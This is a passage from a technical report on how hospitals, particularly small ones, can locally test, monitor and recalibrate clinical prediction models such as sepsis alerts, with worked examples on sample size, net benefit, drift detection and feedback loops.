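The hospital should first write down what staff will do when a score passes the threshold. Here, a nurse will go to the bedside, take a full set of vital signs and call the clinician on duty if worried. The same score could instead put a patient on a watchlist or prompt a transfer. The choice affects every later step, because an unnecessary transfer does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

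Before seeing the results, the hospital should also write down which ones would make it refuse the model, such as catching fewer than 40% of cases before treatment begins or sending more than three alerts a day. If it sets these limits afterward, it can find reasons to accept a model that performs poorly.

The hospital next checks the field mapping, which requires no septic patients. Someone opens the charts of 20 recent patients and compares what the screen shows with what the model received. They check, for example, that lactate arrived in the right units and that the inputs showed when a patient was on oxygen. The hospital then counts how often each input is empty, hour by hour. A blood count missing mostly at night probably reflects laboratory hours, but one missing for every patient is a mapping error.

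### Running the model silently

In a silent evaluation, the model scores real patients as they come in, but clinicians don't see the scores, so the scores can't affect care. This keeps alerts from prompting the cultures and antibiotics that later count as sepsis. The evaluation also tests the live data feed, including late laboratory results and half-finished charts, which a test on old records can miss.

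*The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a silent run of a model that the researchers had built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The AUROC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a new format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. A hospital that buys its model usually can't correct it this way, but it can find the same kinds of fault and report them to the vendor.

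There is no standard way yet for a hospital to test a model on its own patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found that methods for silent evaluation still vary. CANAIRI, an international group, is writing guidance. It made the case for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). Its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

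A hospital that already relies on alerts may be unwilling to switch them off for a test. For this reason, Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of Epic's model silently. Such a hospital can keep its old alerts on while the new version calculates scores in the background, though the old alerts will still influence treatment.

### Deciding who had sepsis, and which scores count

The hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis before it looks at the model's scores, and keep to it. It then needs to check that the computer applies the definition correctly. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the Mass General Brigham team checked 35 randomly chosen records out of nearly 200,000 encounters. Even if a reviewer finds no mistakes in 35 records, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%.

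A small hospital with two septic patients a week has an advantage here, because a nurse can read every septic patient's chart, which a large hospital could not do. The nurse can also phone the receiving hospital about transferred patients, and read the charts of patients who had antibiotics but did not meet the computed definition of sepsis. These checks would catch many of the cases that the definition misses.

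For each patient with sepsis, she notes when staff first acted on suspected sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. Only scores from before that moment count as warnings. Kamran's experiment at Michigan showed how much of a model's apparent accuracy can come from later scores.

The hospital must also decide how to handle the many scores each patient gets. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a model trained on Boston intensive care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they counted a single prediction for each patient, six hours before sepsis began. They prefer the hourly count because it resembles how staff monitor patients. Like Tuttle and colleagues, they warn against comparing patients'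 highest scores when lengths of stay differ. For alerts that interrupt a nurse, the simplest honest method is to count every alert the nurse would have received.

### From measurements to a threshold

At the end of the silent run, the hospital can calculate the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, PPV and the number of alerts per shift. If the model's score is not a probability, as with Epic's version 2, the hospital can check calibration by sorting patients into score bands and recording what share of each band developed sepsis. Staff then know what a score of 30 means on their own ward.

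The hospital can base its initial threshold on how many checks staff can make. If the night nurses can manage one extra check per shift, the hospital uses the silent scores to find the threshold that would have produced about that many alerts, then counts how many septic patients it would have caught. Daily averages can mislead. Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived, so the emergency department would get most of them, often several at once.

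Different parts of a hospital may also need different thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Even then, 36% of the emergency group would have reached the threshold.

### Are the checks worth making?

Net benefit, the measure used in the Danish study of NEWS, depends on how many false alarms staff would accept to find one more true case. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the formula:

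Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × z / (1 − z)

The first part is the share of all patients who are true cases and set off an alert. The second is the share who set off a false alarm, multiplied by z / (1 − z), which is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a true case. Here, z is the lowest risk at which a patient is worth checking. If staff set that at 5%, they accept 19 false alarms for each true case, so z / (1 − z) is 1/19.

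Suppose the model at the 25-bed hospital has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%. In a year it flags 60 of the 100 septic patients and 654 of the 10,900 others. If 19 false alarms offset one true case, the net benefit is 60 − 654/19, or about 26. Dividing by 11,000 patients gives the formula's answer, 0.0023. The alerts are worth as much as finding 26 septic patients a year with no false alarms.

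The table shows the same calculation for checking every patient and for a lower threshold, at which the model catches 82 cases but sets off 2,071 false alarms. Having no alerts has a net benefit of zero.

| False alarms staff accept per true case | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (z = 10%) | −13 | −148 | −1,111 |
| 19 (z = 5%) | 26 | −27 | −474 |
| 99 (z = 1%) | 53 | 61 | −10 |

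Decision curve analysis plots these results across a range of z. Staff who would accept only nine false alarms per true case are better off without the model. The lower threshold is the better choice only if staff would make at least 64 extra checks to find one more case. That many may be reasonable if each check is a quick look at the bedside, but hardly if each leads to a course of antibiotics. At Mass General Brigham, the model was useful only at low values of z.

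The calculation counts every septic patient flagged as a full benefit, including those whom staff were already treating. If doctors had already acted on 30 of the 60, the alerts would find only 30 new cases, and the net benefit at 19 false alarms per true case would fall from 26 to −4. The hospital would then be paying for a model that added to nurses' work without making patients safer. Avoiding this overcount is the strongest practical reason for the nurse to note when treatment began.

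### Subgroups, and the decision

A small hospital usually has too few patients to measure a model's accuracy for each subgroup. If 20 of the 100 septic patients are over 85 and the model detects sepsis in 12 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be from about 39% to 81%. The hospital can still compare how often each group triggers alerts and how often the model's inputs are missing for each group, because both measures use all patients, not just those with sepsis. If patients who need an interpreter have half as many recorded vital signs as others, that gap is worth fixing regardless of how well the model performs.

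After the test, the hospital can use the model, change something and test again, or refuse it. It might correct an input, move the threshold, or use the alert only in the emergency department. Refusing should be a real option, because a hospital with one nurse on the ward at night may do better with a paper score and a standing order for blood tests.

### How long 100 cases a year takes

The weakness of this procedure is that it includes few septic patients. After six months the hospital has seen only 50. If the model flagged 30 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The hospital therefore can't tell whether the model misses half of septic patients or catches nearly three-quarters of them.

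Some measurements become reliable much sooner than others. The table shows the 95% intervals the hospital could expect if the model's true AUROC were 0.89, its true sensitivity 60% and its true specificity 94%.

| | Three months | Six months | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 25 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 41–79% | 46–74% | 50–70% | 55–65% |
| PPV | 4–12% | 6–11% | 6–10% | 7–9% |
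| Specificity | 93.1–94.9% | 93.4–94.6% | 93.6–94.4% | 93.8–94.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.96 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.87–0.91 |

Within three months, the hospital can estimate the model's specificity and number of alerts almost exactly, because both depend mostly on patients without sepsis. It can also estimate PPV well enough to be useful. Only the sensitivity estimate stays imprecise for years, because it depends entirely on patients with sepsis.

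The rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which drew repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset to see how the results for six published models changed. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites stricter advice to have more than 250 patients with the outcome and 250 without.

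Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no single sample size is right for testing every model. They simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19. Each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Although the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, the estimated rate of deterioration among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30% across studies. A hospital that got one of the high estimates could have rejected a good model.

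The method calculates how many patients a hospital needs to measure a model's performance as precisely as it wants. The user enters the expected share of patients with the outcome, the expected AUROC and calibration, and the spread of predicted risks. Free software then calculates how many patients each performance measure needs, and the largest number is the required sample size. For the COVID-19 model, measuring the AUROC to within about 0.05 required 347 patients, but measuring calibration required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The old minimum of 100 cases would have left the calibration curve uncertain by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of its range.

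For measures that depend on a threshold, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, supply similar formulas. The number of cases needed to measure sensitivity is:

Cases = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (standard error)²

The suggested width for the 95% confidence interval is 10 percentage points or less. Dividing 0.10 by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.0255. If the model's sensitivity is 60%, the hospital needs 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0255², or about 369 cases. At 100 cases a year, collecting them takes about three years and eight months.

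The wait can be much longer under some definitions of sepsis. Under SEP-1, each of Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals would see only about 20 cases a year and would need about 18 years to make the same measurement.

Measuring AUROC takes far fewer cases. By the formula that Riley and colleagues use, about 43 cases are enough to measure an AUROC of 0.89 to within 0.05, which would take five months at the 25-bed hospital. *powerROC* (2025) is a web tool that does this calculation from the expected AUROC, the prevalence and the desired width of the confidence interval. An AUROC of 0.89 is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients, but it is little help in predicting what nurses will experience.

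A hospital doesn't always need a precise estimate. If it would use any model that catches more than 40% of cases, then 30 out of 50 is enough, because the whole interval lies above 40%. If its minimum is 60%, even 400 cases caught at the same rate wouldn't show whether the model meets it. Setting the minimum in advance therefore also lets the hospital estimate how long to wait.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues develop this idea formally. They planned an imaginary test of the same COVID-19 model in London, using its results from eight other British regions. To be 90% sure of meeting all their precision targets, they would have needed 1,181 patients. They would have needed only 306 to be 90% sure of choosing correctly between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one, at a risk threshold of 20%. They settled on 522 because increasing the sample to 1,181 would have added only 8.8% to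 the expected gain in net benefit. More than four in ten of these patients deteriorated, so a sepsis study would need many more patients to get the same number of cases. But the argument suits small hospitals well, because they need to decide whether to use a model rather than publish an estimate of its performance.

### Ways around the shortage

Old records are the easiest source of extra cases. If the vendor can run the model on the past three years of records, the hospital immediately has 300 septic patients and can measure sensitivity to within about 5.5 percentage points. But stored records can differ from the data the model would have received live. For example, a blood result may be stored under the time when the nurse drew the sample, although the model would have received it 80 minutes later. The hospital may also have had a different laboratory and different doctors three years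 ago. A short silent run afterwards can show whether the model's live scores are similar to its scores on the old records.

Pooling results with other hospitals is faster. Ten similar hospitals would have 1,000 cases in a year, enough to measure the model's average sensitivity to within three percentage points. But if the model caught 75% of cases at five of them and 45% at the other five, the pooled result would be 60%, with a narrow confidence interval, and would be 15 points off at every hospital. Hospitals should therefore share results for each site as well as the average, and pool only with hospitals that have similar patients, laboratories and transfer practices. A partner that supplies most of the records is a poor choice, as Brown and colleagues found in Tennessee.

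Hospitals that can't share patient records can use federated evaluation, in which each one runs the same analysis on its own data and sends only the results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems each analysed their own encounters and no patient data moved between them. For sensitivity and PPV, each hospital only has to send four counts: true alerts, false alerts, missed patients and correctly unflagged patients. This protects privacy but can hide data errors, because the coordinating team can't see, for example, that one hospital's lactate values are in the wrong units. Each hospital also needs someone who can run the code, which many small hospitals don't have.

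A hierarchical model combines a hospital's own data with the average from similar hospitals. Suppose the AI's sensitivity at similar hospitals averages 60% and typically differs from that by about 8 points. At the 25-bed hospital, the AI catches 22 of the first 50 cases, or 44%, with a standard error of 7 points. The hierarchical model weights each source by its precision, so the local result gets a weight of 57% and the average gets 43%. The combined estimate is 51%, with an interval of about 41% to 61%, compared with 30% to 58% from local data alone.

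The gain is about as large as that from 40 more cases, but it depends on the hospital being a typical member of the group. If its sensitivity is low because of a mapping error, the other hospitals' results will pull the estimate up and help hide the fault. Sadatsafavi and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat London as a random draw from British regions, which is plausible within one national health service. The assumption is much less plausible for a critical access hospital if all the earlier results come from teaching hospitals. Sadatsafavi's team uses the earlier results only to plan the study, though they ask why researchers should then discard that knowledge.

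A large hospital can also use its own data to estimate how accurate the model would be at the small hospital. It gives more weight to those of its patients who resemble the small hospital's, for instance older people who arrive through the emergency department and go home the same day, and then measures the model's accuracy on this weighted group. The small hospital only has to describe its patients, without supplying outcomes. But the result still reflects the large hospital's laboratory, ordering habits and record-keeping, so it can't reveal failures caused by differences in these at the small hospital.

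An autoencoder, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues used in their Dutch study, could also help. This neural network learns to compress a patient's data and then rebuild it. It rebuilds the data well for familiar kinds of patients and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error shows how unusual a patient is. The developer trains it once and can share it without sharing any patient's record. If vendors supplied one with each model, a small hospital could check on the first day how many of its patients were unlike those in the training data. Staff could then read those patients' charts first, although the model's predictions for them would not necessarily be wrong.

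A hospital with too few cases for any of this can still test the steps before and after the prediction. It can enter a dozen invented patients into a test copy of the record system and check whether the scores rise when they should. It can also send a practice alert at 2 a.m. and time how long a clinician takes to reach the bedside. If nobody comes for 50 minutes, the hospital has found a delay that two more years of counting cases might not have revealed.

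### Should local testing replace external validation?

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and repeat the test regularly afterwards. The paper calls this "recurring local validation" and argues that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the ultimate test. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies routinely monitor and update the models they run.

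Like Lasko and colleagues, they expect models to do worse at new sites, especially models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, we would have to ask how that was possible. They also note that external studies usually report measures such as AUROC, while safety and usefulness depend on what each hospital does with the score. They cite version 2 of Epic's sepsis model as a sign that vendors have begun to agree.

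One objection to local testing is that the hospitals that need it most are the least able to do it. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) recommends recurring local validation where local data and confirmed outcomes are available. A critical access hospital has little data and few confirmed outcomes, and often has no analyst. If each round of testing takes three years and eight months, the vendor will have replaced the model before the first round ends.

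Youssef and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest a silent period for hospitals with no historical data, and they say that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model. Their example is a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. That example is more favorable than it looks, because deterioration was common among those patients. In the British data that Riley and colleagues use, 100 patients would include 43 cases. The 25-bed hospital would need nearly 4,800 patients to see 43 cases of sepsis.

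They also consider letting a hospital rely on tests from a similar population, but reject this because, they argue, there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and routines. They would still want a pilot phase. This is their best reply to the objection, since a pilot can reveal within weeks whether inputs are faulty or the model produces more alerts than staff can handle.

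Still, their claim that external validation may not even be necessary goes too far for small hospitals. A hospital with 50 cases can get a precise estimate of how well a model finds septic patients only from outside studies. Those studies, preferably at several small hospitals, should measure sensitivity and ranking, while the hospital itself should measure alerts, PPV, missing data and response times. It should also read the chart of every case the model missed. If 12 of the first 15 missed patients arrived at night without a blood count, the hospital has found its problem, even if its estimate of sensitivity has a wide confidence interval.

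### Testing tools that write text

Hospitals also use language models to draft notes, summarise charts or comment on a clinician's plan. According to Richwine and colleagues, generative AI is already more widespread at US hospitals than predictive AI. These tools need a different test because most produce no score to rank or compare with a threshold.

A few models are hybrids. The Mass General Brigham researchers mention newer sepsis models in which a language model reads doctors' and nurses' notes for signs such as confusion or a suspected infection. If such a model produces a risk score, the procedure above still applies. But the way staff write notes becomes one of the inputs, and when a doctor writes "possible sepsis", the model receives that suspicion too. The hospital should then count only scores from before the first such note.

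To test a tool that writes discharge summaries, the hospital could have it summarise past cases and ask two clinicians to compare each summary with the chart. They should check separately for invented facts, omissions and unsafe advice, because omissions are easy to miss in fluent text. A well-written summary that leaves out a new blood thinner is more dangerous than a clumsy but complete one. The sample should include the patients a small hospital finds hardest to document, such as those it transferred at night or treated through an interpreter.

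A hospital can collect test cases faster for summaries than for sepsis, because every summary is a test case and nobody has to wait for a rare illness. If the reviewers find no serious errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The 25-bed hospital sees 300 patients in ten days. Most of the work is reading, because at ten minutes a summary, each reviewer needs 50 hours to read 300.

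Silent testing also works for tools that write text. The tool drafts its text in the background while staff write their own, and reviewers compare the two. Reviewers also need to check cases where the tool flagged nothing. The experts in the Nairobi trial reviewed the tool's serious warnings, but a review of warnings can't measure how many dangerous plans the tool failed to flag.

Language models have two further problems that hardly arise with a fixed risk formula. A model may give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run some cases several times and count a serious error if it appears in any of the answers. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, perhaps without changing anything the user can see, so test results from March may be a poor guide to the tool staff are using in June.

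The hospital can prepare for updates by keeping 50 to 100 graded cases as a fixed test set, hidden from the vendor so that nobody can tune the tool to them. The contract can require the vendor to give notice of every update. After each one, the hospital runs the same cases again, and a clinician reads only the answers that have changed in substance. A second language model could help pick those out, but it might miss the same errors the first one makes, so a clinician should also read some of the answers it marked as unchanged.

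## How can a hospital notice that a model has got worse, and repair it?

A model can also get worse when nobody updates it, because a hospital's patients, machines and habits keep changing after launch. Researchers call the resulting change in the hospital's data "drift". A model that the hospital tested carefully in spring may be less accurate by autumn.

### What changes after launch

*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives examples of changes that can make a model worse, many of them sudden. Laboratories replaced older tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, with more sensitive ones. The old tests were rarely positive unless the patient had had a heart attack, but the new ones can be positive for many reasons, so a model trained on old results may overestimate the danger. A model that predicted deaths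 in intensive care abruptly lost accuracy when the hospital replaced its data management software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

A change in coding can look like an epidemic. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality fell. Presumably hospitals had begun to label milder illness as sepsis. A hospital that checked its model against billing codes could have seen the model's sensitivity fall sharply, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. Codes can also miss a real change, such as the arrival of a new disease. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, as Butler and colleagues note, so earlier records list it under other lung conditions.

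Treatment habits also affect a model's inputs. If a hospital adds lactate to the standard tests for every admission, a model that treats a lactate order as a sign of trouble will raise every admitted patient's score. A new version of the model affects scores even more directly, and a score of 30 may no longer mean what it did the day before.

### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

The best-documented case is from early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Boston and St. Louis. The study used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Each row of the table covers the week starting on the day shown.

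| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% but alerts rose by 43%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but that can't fully explain the change. Even if none of the missing patients had set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The patients who remained or newly arrived must have set off more alerts than the earlier ones.

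Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital could have noticed the problem sooner by tracking the share of patients with an alert, which had already risen from 9% to 11% in the second week after the first case. Alerts per day were still slightly below normal that week and didn't leave their usual range until a week later. The share is therefore worth tracking as well as the count, especially when the number of patients is changing.

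The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the model may have ranked patients as well as before. Many of the alerts may even have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus, so even a correct alert could be less useful than before.

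The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones. A small hospital would therefore have had to count its own alerts rather than rely on its network's average. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even hospitals with ample staff and money can act on only so many alerts.

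### Why a useful alert spoils its own statistics

A hospital can easily count a model's alerts, but the model's accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor who gets the warning gives fluids and a steroid, and the pressure never falls. The warning may have saved the patient, but it counts as a false alarm in the record.

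Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a dehydrated patient with failing kidneys sets off a sepsis alert but has no infection. The alert prompts a nurse to take a blood culture and a doctor to start antibiotics, to be safe. Under a definition based on cultures, antibiotics and organ failure, the patient now counts as septic, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

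The table applies both effects to the 1,000 invented patients from the start of the report, 120 of whom set off an alert. In the second column, treatment prevents 10 of the 24 events the model correctly predicted. In the third, 12 false alarms are recorded as sepsis.

| | Alerts change nothing | Treatment prevents 10 events | Alerts create 12 recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 24 | 14 | 36 |
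| False alarms | 96 | 106 | 84 |
| All recorded cases | 40 | 30 | 52 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 47% | 69% |
| PPV | 20% | 12% | 30% |

The model gives each patient the same score in all three columns. Both effects can occur at once and partly cancel out, so a steady PPV doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

The most dangerous feedback loop makes a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel's team imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant patient, who doesn't get the machine and dies. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, its prediction for similar patients falls to zero. A remote hospital could create the same loop by using a mortality score to decide which patients to send on a long ambulance transfer. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in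 *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such models can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk after launch. They add that a model that stays well calibrated after launch may be useless for decisions, because if events still occur exactly as often as predicted, acting on the predictions may have prevented none of them.

Doctors' test-ordering habits also distort the statistics on a model's performance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested a model from one hospital on patients elsewhere, using outcomes that appear in the record only if a doctor ordered the relevant test. Correcting only for the missing outcomes, or only for the differences between the patient groups, could misrepresent how well the model worked.

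Recording what staff did after each alert is more useful than measuring accuracy only in untreated patients. Staff tend to treat the patients with the highest scores, so the untreated patients are a biased sample. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if staff usually follow a model's advice, a fall in its apparent accuracy could be a sign of success.

### Withholding alerts at random

A cleaner method is to hide a small random share of alerts and compare those patients' outcomes with those of patients whose alerts were shown. Because the alerts are hidden at random, the comparison shows whether alerts help. The outcomes of patients with hidden alerts also show how accurate the model is when its alerts don't affect care.

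Hiding alerts puts patients at risk because nobody sees their warnings. The 25-bed hospital in the previous section gets about 714 alerts a year, 60 of them for patients with sepsis. If it hid one in ten alerts, about six septic patients a year would go without a warning. The hospital would learn little for that risk, since the hidden alerts would give a PPV of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 17%. A hospital system with fifty times as many patients would learn far more from hiding the same share, but it would also withhold many more warnings.

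Withholding alerts is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether they help. The Yale kidney trial withheld alerts for half its patients because of this uncertainty, and its results justified the doubt. Withholding them is much harder to defend once nurses rely on them, unless the nurses know some will be missing. A hospital could limit the test to scores just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but then it would learn nothing about the patients with the highest scores.

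Trials that assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model don't require hiding individual alerts, but they are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date. Another proposal is to build models that predict what would happen under a particular treatment. Developers would need to do this rather than small hospitals, because it requires trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

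### What to watch when cases are few

A small hospital can learn most from measures that include every patient or every alert, because these accumulate quickly.

| What to watch | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, by hour of day | Daily or weekly | A renamed test, a broken data feed or a slower laboratory |
| The spread of scores | Weekly | Different patients, a software update or a new model version |
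| Alerts per day and the share of patients with one | Weekly | Any of these, or a new outbreak |
| Alerts answered and time to the bedside | Monthly | Alert fatigue or too few staff |
| Septic patients without a useful alert | Every case | A fault that affects one kind of patient |

A control chart helps separate real changes from chance. The hospital plots a count over time and draws limits around its usual average, commonly three standard deviations above and below it. At 714 alerts a year, a typical week has about 14, and without a real change the weekly count will nearly always stay between 3 and 24. The chart would probably show a doubling of alerts within a week or two, but a 43% rise, as in the 24 hospitals, would take about seven weeks on average to show.

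A problem takes much longer to show up in missed cases. The model at this hospital normally misses 40 septic patients a year, or 10 a quarter. If its sensitivity fell from 60% to 40%, it would miss about 15 a quarter, but the count would have to reach 20 to cross the usual upper limit, which would take two years on average. Because the chart gains only four points a year, the hospital can use a stricter limit without many false alarms. If it investigated any quarter with 17 or more missed cases, it would notice the fall after about nine months on average, with one false alarm about every nine years. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses from one quarter to the next, can also detect a lasting change sooner.

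Trigger values borrowed from elsewhere can work badly at a small hospital. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews and a new validation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. If the 10% is a relative change, chance alone would set off the first trigger in about six of every ten quarters at a hospital with 25 cases a quarter. The second trigger could miss a serious decline, since a fall in AUROC from 0.89 to 0.80 would not set it off.

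Reading the charts of missed patients is therefore better than waiting for a statistic to change. If staff find two patients in a month whose blood counts never reached the model, they have enough reason to call the laboratory. After every update to the record software, they can also run the dozen invented patients from the local test through the model again and check whether their scores have changed. A hospital that switches to a new version of the model can leave the old one running silently, as the four health systems with Epic's version 2 did. If both versions' scores jump in the same week, the cause is probably the patients or the data feed, not the new version.

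### Detecting failure without knowing the outcomes

Researchers have tried to automate this monitoring so that it needs no confirmed outcomes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues built such a system for a model that predicts whether patients will die within two weeks, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The system uses a statistical test to check whether the model's predictions for recent patients differ from those for earlier patients by more than chance would explain.

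The system detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP for heart failure and D-dimer for clots. These changes mattered because the model's AUROC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12. The system did not flag a switch to high-sensitivity troponin tests at two hospitals, which may have been correct, since not every new test harms a model. Averaging over a long period can hide a short crisis. The system found no overall shift when it treated the pandemic as a single period, but it found one in April 2020 when it examined 14 days at a time.

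Such a test detects that the data have changed, not that the model has got worse. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (June 2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tried to separate the two with a method called D3M. Developers first train a model that can produce many slightly different versions of itself, all consistent with the training data. They then measure how much these versions disagree about familiar patients. After launch, the method raises an alarm if the versions disagree unusually strongly about a new group of patients.

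The idea is that the training data no longer determine the right answer for those patients, so the model's predictions for them are probably unreliable. On hospital records, D3M raised few false alarms over several years in which the model stayed accurate. It also detected the deterioration when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients, which is encouraging for hospitals with elderly patients.

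D3M was much less dependable on small samples. The researchers tested it on a heart disease dataset from four patient groups, where they knew that the model had got worse, and allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10%. D3M detected the failure 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The dip at 20 patients is probably noise, because the results varied a lot between runs. A simpler method, which trains a second model to tell old patients from new ones, reached 98% with 50 patients, though such methods can also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that detecting drift depends heavily on the number of patients.

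D3M can also fail if the original model is poorly trained, and more patients can't fix this. The model's possible versions may differ as much in their predictions for familiar patients as for new ones, in which case D3M detects failures hardly more often than it raises false alarms. More generally, no method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect that patients with the same readings have become more likely to die. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that shift detectors can't measure how much accuracy a model has lost without data on patients' outcomes.

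For now, these methods are mainly useful to vendors and large hospital systems. D3M has to be part of the model's training and needs a neural network or something similar, so a small hospital can't add it to Epic's version 2, which consists of decision trees. The hospital would catch many of the same problems by counting blank fields and alerts in a spreadsheet.

### Repairs, starting with those that need the least data

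A hospital should check for broken inputs before it adjusts the model. If lactate results arrive in the wrong units, any statistical correction will fit the faulty data and become wrong once someone fixes the units.

If the inputs are sound, the easiest repair is to change the alert threshold. To limit the number of alerts, the hospital can choose a new threshold from a few weeks of scores, but it needs confirmed cases to know how many more patients will be missed. Changing the threshold doesn't improve the ranking of patients or correct the predicted risks shown to clinicians.

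An intercept correction, the repair for label shift, changes those risks by multiplying every patient's odds by the same number. Suppose a model is well calibrated at hospitals where 3.9% of patients have sepsis, as at Mass General Brigham's academic centres, and a critical access hospital with a rate of 0.9% installs it. If nothing else differs, the correction is:

New odds = old odds × (0.009 / 0.991) / (0.039 / 0.961) = old odds × 0.22

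A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of 0.056, or a risk of about 5%. A predicted 50% becomes 18%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the hospital could get the same alerts by leaving the predictions alone and raising its threshold from 5% to 19%. But correcting the risks lets a doctor take "5%" literally.

Assuming that nothing else differs is a strong assumption, because the small hospital's patients are probably less ill, so the model already gives many of them lower risks. Suppose its uncorrected predictions average 1.5%, while 0.9% of patients develop sepsis. Multiplying the predicted odds by roughly 0.6 would then correct them, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 13%. Multiplying by 0.22 instead would correct twice for the patients being less ill, and would show a patient with a 13% risk as having a 5% risk.

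The hospital should therefore choose the multiplier that makes the predicted risks for its own patients add up to the number of cases it observed. With 25 cases, that number could be off by about 40% in either direction by chance, and with 100 cases by about 20%. The correction also fails if the model is wrong about particular patients, such as those who arrive at night without a blood count, because one multiplier can't raise their predicted risks and lower everyone else's.

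A slope correction deals with predictions that are too extreme. It works on the logarithm of the odds, which it multiplies by one number before adding another:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

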